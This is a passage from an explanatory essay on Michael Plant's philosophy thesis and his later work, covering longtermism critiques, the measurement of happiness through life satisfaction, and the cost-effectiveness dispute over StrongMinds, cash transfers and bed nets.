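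Plant does think we can rule out some problems quickly, for instance if no solution is feasible, other people will solve the problem anyway, or it is too small to be worth the effort. He compares this to choosing a holiday: you can reject a whole country because it is too expensive, but in the end you have to visit a particular place. But people may reject a problem before they have found its best solution and then never look at it again. Plant suspects this partly explains why effective altruists overlooked mental health.

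Plant quotes two effective altruists who see the method differently. Michael Dickens wrote that the framework assesses problems, not solutions, and Robert Wiblin defended an earlier version as a set of rules of thumb for when information is too scarce to estimate cost-effectiveness. Wiblin's defence works well for people deciding where to look. Someone choosing a research career hopes to find solutions that nobody has found yet, and a large problem that few people work on is a sensible choice. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, has used importance, neglectedness and tractability in this way to identify promising areas, such as reducing exposure to lead. It also tries to equalise the good done by the last dollar in each area, which requires estimates for particular grants.

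Plant calls his proposal modest and denies that the method is deeply mistaken. His argument applies mainly to people who treat a quick score of a whole problem as if it were evidence about what their money would do.

### The reviews of MacAskill and Open Philanthropy

Plant returned to both subjects in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* (2023), a review of MacAskill's 2022 book defending longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. MacAskill argues that future people count, that there could be a lot of them, and that we can make their lives go better. Plant objects that these premises are less simple than MacAskill suggests. He argues that people on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, but most people of the far future are hypothetical because our choices determine whether they ever live, and it is much less clear that hypothetical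 people count. He adds that a policy that leads to Bob being born instead of Angela has not made anybody's life go better.

Plant adds that the conclusion would not follow even if the premises were true. Philosophers count, there could be many of them, and we can improve their lives, but that does not make helping philosophers a key moral priority. MacAskill would also have to compare longtermism with alternatives such as reducing global poverty, which he does not do in the book.

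Plant also doubts that we can shape the far future. MacAskill's longest-lasting historical example is the abolition of slavery, which MacAskill thinks might never have happened without the early abolitionists. Plant generously supposes that they brought it forward by 300 years, which is still short compared with the million-year view in MacAskill's book. Plant is also sceptical that the prospect of artificial general intelligence makes this a uniquely important moment, since people may always think their own time is special. But he does not dismiss the technology itself, and wrote after the release of GPT-4 that it "now seems a very present concern".

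That remark is part of his last objection, that longtermism might change little in practice because people already have reason to worry about AI, pandemics and wars for their own sake. But Plant's thesis suggests it could change a lot. On the thesis's corrected figures, a Totalist would rank reducing extinction risk 35 times above bed nets, while someone with a strict person-affecting view would rank it at least about 40 times below them. They would therefore divide a budget very differently, even if both worried about pandemics.

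A critic on the EA Forum replied that longtermists need not care about creating people, because they can also try to improve the future for whoever lives in it, for example by preventing a permanent dictatorship. MacAskill makes the same point in the book. The critic added that past failures to shape the far future prove little, because few people had tried and nobody had the means to destroy humanity. Plant answered that he had claimed only that neutrality about creating people weakens the case for longtermism. He said that in practice longtermists mainly try to prevent existential risks so that many happy generations can exist, and that neutrality undermines the case for doing so.

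A year before the book review, Plant (2022) asked a large funder to state its moral assumptions in *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy’s Cause Prioritisation Framework*. Open Philanthropy compared extra years of life with extra income without saying what view it took of death or population ethics. Plant and his colleagues had crudely estimated that preventing a small child's death was worth 154 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year on deprivationism, but only 33 times as much on the time-relative interest account. Since Open Philanthropy already divided its money between worldviews it found plausible, Plant suggested that it do the same for different views about death and well-being.

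Alexander Berger, then the foundation's co-chief executive, replied that every extra worldview has practical drawbacks, and that the foundation worries less than philosophers do about being consistent. He cared whether a criticism would change what it funded. The foundation's analysis had found that choosing the wrong moral weight usually sacrificed only 2 to 5% of the good it could do. Plant answered that this might be true within a narrow range of moral views, but that the range itself was in dispute. Berger had also argued that Totalists might value saving children more than Plant supposed, because the children would later have children of their own. Plant took this as a further reason for the foundation to decide what it thinks about population ethics.

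## Measuring happiness and using it to compare charities

Plant thinks GiveWell is partly asking a factual question when it polls its staff on how to weigh lives against money. Two people who agree that happiness is what matters can still disagree about how much of it a cash transfer or a course of therapy produces. If they can measure happiness, they should settle the disagreement that way, just as they would use scales to find out whether giraffes weigh more than buffaloes. Plant argues in his fourth chapter that people's ratings of their own lives are a good enough measure, and in his seventh he uses them to compare charities.

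### Life satisfaction as a stand-in for happiness

Plant defines happiness as the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, so it depends only on how good each moment feels and how long it lasts. An ideal instrument would record a person's feelings continuously. Researchers have come closest by prompting people during the day to report how they feel, but this is intrusive and has produced too little data for comparing charities. Plant therefore uses the question "How satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", answered on a scale from 0 to 10. People can answer it in about 30 seconds, and many large surveys already include it.

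Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of their life, not a report of their feelings, so it can only serve as a proxy for happiness. Plant cites a correlation between the two of 0.55 to 0.62 across countries but only 0.38 across individuals, which means that differences in life satisfaction account for about 14% of the variation in people's feelings. Income, health, work, marriage and friendship tend to be associated with both, which supports using the proxy, but the sizes of the effects differ. A rise in income has only 40% as much effect on feelings as on life satisfaction, and Plant's later results depend heavily on how he corrects for this.

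### Testing a measure of something nobody can see

Researchers cannot check a happiness rating directly against the happiness itself. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence and personality, and their solution is construct validation. They work out how a good measure should behave, given what else they know, and then test whether it does. The measure must also be reliable, meaning it gives similar results in similar circumstances. Reliability is not enough, since bathroom scales give consistent readings but don't measure height.

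Measures of life satisfaction are fairly reliable and valid. When people answer the question again within two weeks, their two answers correlate at 0.5 to 0.7. People who rate their lives highly smile more with their eyes, and their friends rate them as happier. In a Finnish survey, life satisfaction predicted suicide rates 20 years later. When Plant was writing, national averages were about 7.5 in Finland, Denmark and Norway, and about 3 in South Sudan, the Central African Republic and Afghanistan.

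The Easterlin paradox is more awkward for measures of happiness. Richer people are more satisfied than poorer people in the same country, but average satisfaction in rich countries has stayed broadly flat as their economies have grown. Plant's explanation is that people compare themselves with those around them, so a rise in income that everyone shares doesn't make them more satisfied. This is plausible, but it also illustrates a weakness of construct validation. When a measure doesn't fit the theory it is being tested against, researchers can often revise the theory instead of rejecting the measure.

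Even a measure that passes all these tests may only put people in the right order. To add up a charity's effects, we also need to know that a rise from 4 to 5 is as large as a rise from 7 to 8, and that a one-point rise is the same size for everyone.

### Does one point mean the same for everyone?

Plant sets out six conditions that are together sufficient:

1. Happiness or satisfaction itself comes in amounts, so that one change can be twice as large as another.
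2. People's answers rise in a straight line with how they actually feel.
3. Each person uses the scale in the same way over time.
4. People have the same maximum and minimum capacities for happiness.
5. People in a given society use the ends of the scale for those extremes.
6. Different societies use the scale in the same way.

Plant considers the third and fourth conditions the most doubtful. If any condition except the first fails, he says, researchers can correct the scores. For example, if Welsh people were 10% happier than their answers suggest, researchers could raise the Welsh scores. But they would first need to know the size of the error, and Plant admits he has no clear method for finding it.

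For several of the conditions, Plant relies on the argument that differences in how people use the scale average out. Some people are cautious with high scores and others are generous. If these differences are random, they cancel out in a large sample, and an average gain of one point means the same in one group as in another. The argument fails when the differences all run in one direction, which may happen in charity evaluation. Suppose therapy teaches patients to stop comparing their lives with an ideal one, and their ratings rise by more than their happiness does. A larger sample would not remove this error, and neither would a randomised trial, which balances differences that existed before the treatment but not one that the treatment creates.

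**Straight-line answers.** One alternative to the second condition is that each extra point represents twice as much happiness. Someone who answered 7 would then be only an eighth as happy as someone who answered 10. Plant finds this implausibly low and doubts that people could do the logarithms. But in his first chapter he says most of his own waking hours feel only mildly good. If 10 represents the best a person can feel, an eighth of that might be about right.

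The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed another alternative, in which the steps between scores are larger near the ends because people must fit rare extremes into a short scale. Plant replies with a study that asked people to recall and rate an extremely good moment. Of those who rated it below 10, 40% said that nobody can reach the top score. The gap between a 9 and a 10 may therefore reflect temperament more than happiness.

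Better evidence for the straight line comes from asking people about their feelings twice. Their answers varied by about the same amount at every level of the scale, which is what equal steps would produce if real feelings fluctuate equally at every level. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022), Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald tracked about 700,000 people and found that the lower someone rated a job, a relationship or a neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave it, in a pattern close to a straight line. This also supports the straight line but does not prove it, because the link between unhappiness and leaving might itself be curved.

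**Stable use over time.** Plant imagines Sam, who rates his happiness at 7 while playing tennis, then loses the ability to walk, and later gives the same rating while playing chess. Either Sam has adapted and is as happy as before, or he has realised how bad life can get and now uses 7 for a lower level of happiness. Plant argues that if people reset their scales after every upheaval, their ratings would always recover. But ratings recover after bereavement and not after unemployment, and he can think of no reason why only bereavement would lead people to reset their scales. Ng could reply that people reset them only after experiences outside the range they had imagined.

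Plant suggested asking people who had lived through major events whether they had changed how they answer. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik's *Is it possible to raise national happiness?* (2025) takes a similar approach, using old American surveys in which people rated both their current and past lives. After correcting for changes in how people used the scale, they found that Americans' well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. If they are right, the Easterlin paradox arises partly because people reset their scales, and Plant's third condition fails over long periods. But people remember past feelings badly. A drift over decades also matters much less to a trial that lasts a year or two.

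Plant's best evidence that satisfaction scores can be compared across cultures is that immigrants to Canada from over 100 countries report much the same satisfaction as other Canadians. He infers that people's circumstances determine their answers. But the same result would appear if immigrants picked up the Canadian way of using the scale.

Plant, now research director of the Happier Lives Institute, returned to these questions in a 2024 working paper, *A happy probability about happiness (and other) scales*. He argues that survey respondents want researchers to understand them, so they interpret the scale as they expect others to, with equal steps between realistic extremes. He calls this a tentative defence. In the thesis, too, he recommends only that we treat the scores as comparable until there is good evidence that they are not.

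### Why mental health stood out

In the survey data Plant uses, which come from rich countries, depression or anxiety lowers a person's life satisfaction by about 0.7 points, while doubling their income raises it by only 0.12. That gain is also roughly offset by losses in other people's satisfaction. Yet neither Singer's nor MacAskill's 2015 book mentions mental health.

Plant thinks this is because they relied on income and on quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count a year of full health as 1 and death as 0. To set the values in between, researchers ask members of the public how many years of healthy life they would consider equal to ten years with some illness. Paul Dolan and Robert Metcalfe found that people would give up about 15% of their remaining years to cure some difficulty walking, and about the same to cure moderate anxiety or depression. But among people who had these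 problems, anxiety or depression was associated with a loss of life satisfaction ten times as large as that for difficulty walking, and a loss in daily feelings 18 times as large.

Plant explains the gap by arguing that people can picture a walking stick more easily than a low mood, and forget that they would get used to the stick. He accepts that part of the gap may arise because people care about things besides happiness. Depression is also partly defined by low mood, so some link with low ratings is inevitable. This is not a problem if the goal is to reduce unhappiness, but the link does not show how much a treatment would help.

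In his sixth chapter, Plant proposes "cause mapping". A donor first lists the main problems, the ways of making progress on each and the obstacles to using them, and then estimates the cost-effectiveness of the solutions this suggests. When Plant applied the method to happiness, the options included psychotherapy and drug policy reform as well as poverty relief.

### StrongMinds, cash and deworming

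StrongMinds treats depression with group therapy in low-income countries, mainly Uganda and Zambia. When Plant was writing, nobody had measured its effect on life satisfaction, so he pieced together an estimate, mostly from British data. Patients with depression score 10.5 points worse than other people on a standard questionnaire, and treatment improves their score by about 4.5 points. If depression costs 0.7 points of life satisfaction, treatment restores:

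0.7 × 4.5 ÷ 10.5 = 0.3 points

Plant cuts this by a third, to 0.2, because most trials of therapy took place in better-resourced settings. If the benefit then fades by a quarter each year, it adds up to about 0.75 points over ten years. StrongMinds spent $102 per patient, so $1,000 bought 7.4 WELLBYs.

Plant compares StrongMinds with GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households. A trial found that recipients' life satisfaction was about 0.3 points higher after four months. Plant assumes that the gain lasts a year and that all five members of a household share it, so an average transfer of $750 produces 1.5 WELLBYs, or 2 per $1,000. On these assumptions, StrongMinds is 3.7 times as cost-effective. The household assumption favours cash, since Plant counts no benefit to the families of therapy patients.

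He next converts life satisfaction into happiness. Mental health has about 40% more effect on feelings than on life satisfaction, and income has 60% less, so the figures become 10.4 for StrongMinds and 0.8 for GiveDirectly, a ratio of 13. GiveWell rated the four deworming charities on its list between 5.5 and 18.3 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly. Plant takes these ratings at face value and concludes that StrongMinds is roughly as cost-effective as the best of the four.

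That conclusion depends entirely on the conversion. Measured by life satisfaction, StrongMinds is only 3.7 times as good as cash, which puts it behind all four deworming charities. Someone who accepts Plant's numbers but thinks life satisfaction is what matters should therefore choose deworming. Plant presents his estimate as a first attempt and agrees that donors should probably not move their money until there is better evidence. He wanted to show that measuring happiness is practical and could suggest new priorities.

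### Where living is no better than not existing

A gain from 4 to 5 is one point wherever the neutral point lies. The value of an extra year of life, however, depends on how far above that point the person is. Average life satisfaction in Kenya, where the Against Malaria Foundation works, was 4.4. On deprivationism, saving a child for 60 years is worth:

60 × (4.4 − neutral point) WELLBYs

At $4,500 per life, this gives the following results.

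| Neutral point | Bed nets, WELLBYs per $1,000 | StrongMinds, WELLBYs per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −8.0 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 18.7 | 7.4 |
| 0 | 58.7 | 7.4 |

(The thesis has higher figures for bed nets because its sums use $3,500 per life, although the text says $4,500.)

If the neutral point is 5, treating depression does much more good than saving children. If it is 0, Plant calculates that saving children is about seven times as good, using his happiness figure for StrongMinds. With the cost corrected, saving children is five to six times as good using that figure, and eight times as good using the life satisfaction figure in the table. The two charities are equally good at a neutral point of about 3.8.

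Both ends of the range cause problems. A neutral point of 5 implies that saving an average Kenyan child does harm, which Plant does not find plausible. If the neutral point is 0, no one can report a life that is not worth living. Plant left open where the neutral point lies.

Plant and two colleagues returned to the comparison between the Against Malaria Foundation and StrongMinds in a 2022 EA Forum post, *The elephant in the bednet*. They combined different neutral points with different accounts of how bad death is. Under the assumptions most favourable to bed nets, the foundation was 1.3 times as cost-effective as StrongMinds. Under the least favourable, StrongMinds was 12 times as cost-effective as the foundation. In 2023, the Happier Lives Institute kept StrongMinds as a top charity and added the foundation as a second.

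### The dispute over StrongMinds

Plant had founded the institute partly to find out whether treating depression could be as cost-effective as giving cash. Its researchers assessed 76 mental health programmes and identified StrongMinds as one of the best. In his 2021 forum post *Donating money, buying happiness*, Plant reported that StrongMinds was about 12 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. The institute gave the figure as nine in its 2022 recommendation, which counted effects on other household members.

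GiveWell reviewed the estimate in 2023 and reached a much less favourable view. Its best guess was that StrongMinds was about a quarter as cost-effective as the programmes GiveWell could fund with its next dollar. It thought the institute had overestimated how much a patient's therapy helps her family. It also expected therapy to work less well outside a trial. Published trials were themselves likely to exaggerate the benefits, in its view, because patients may tell researchers what they want to hear and disappointing studies may never appear. GiveWell acknowledged that its adjustments were subjective, and thought StrongMinds could be anywhere from 5% to 80% as cost-effective as the programmes it could otherwise fund. The two organisations therefore disagreed largely about how much to discount weak evidence, and measuring happiness does not resolve that question.

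The institute published a new version of its analysis in November 2023 and revised several parts of it within months, as it explained in an interim report (Happier Lives Institute, 2024). It updated the analysis again in November 2024, after which The Unjournal, which arranges independent reviews of research, had outside experts examine it. The institute agreed with some of their criticisms and disputed others, and in part of its reply it discussed how much such estimates depend on researchers' judgement.

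A trial by Sarah Baird and colleagues cast more direct doubt on StrongMinds, finding only small benefits from a version of its therapy for teenage girls in Uganda. In October 2025 the Happier Lives Institute published answers to people who asked why it still recommended the charity.

The latest estimate, in the Happier Lives Institute's *How we vet charities*, draws on 84 studies of psychotherapy, a trial of StrongMinds' own programme and the charity's monitoring data. Treating one person now costs about $45 and produces 1.8 WELLBYs, or 40 per $1,000. A $1,000 cash transfer produces 9.2 WELLBYs but costs $1,221 to deliver, so cash produces 7.55 per $1,000. StrongMinds is therefore 5.3 times as cost-effective as cash. The institute points out that therapy goes to people with depression, while cash goes to poor people whether or not they are depressed.

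These figures also change the comparison with bed nets. At GiveWell's more recent cost of $5,500 per life, and with life satisfaction still at 4.4, saving children is more cost-effective than StrongMinds only if the neutral point is below about 0.7. In the thesis, the threshold was 3.8. The comparison is slightly biased against bed nets, because the new StrongMinds figure includes benefits to the patient's household, while the bed net figure includes only benefits to the child. It also relies on the institute's estimate, and applying GiveWell's scepticism about the earlier estimate would raise the threshold again.

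Donors who already prefer improving lives can ignore the neutral point. The Happier Lives Institute says that Giving What We Can, which assesses charity evaluators, highlighted the promise of the institute's recommended charities for these donors.

The Happier Lives Institute's other top charity, Friendship Bench, provides therapy in Zimbabwe at an estimated 49 WELLBYs per $1,000. But the institute paused that recommendation to reassess it, and said it expected to decide by the end of November 2026. The Against Malaria Foundation is no longer on its list. The two charities with the highest estimates now work outside mental health. Pure Earth, which campaigns against lead in cosmetics in Ghana, is estimated at 105 WELLBYs per $1,000, and Taimaka, which treats malnourished infants, at 66. The institute calls both "promising" because it has studied them in less depth, and it expects their figures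 to fall somewhat when it studies them further.
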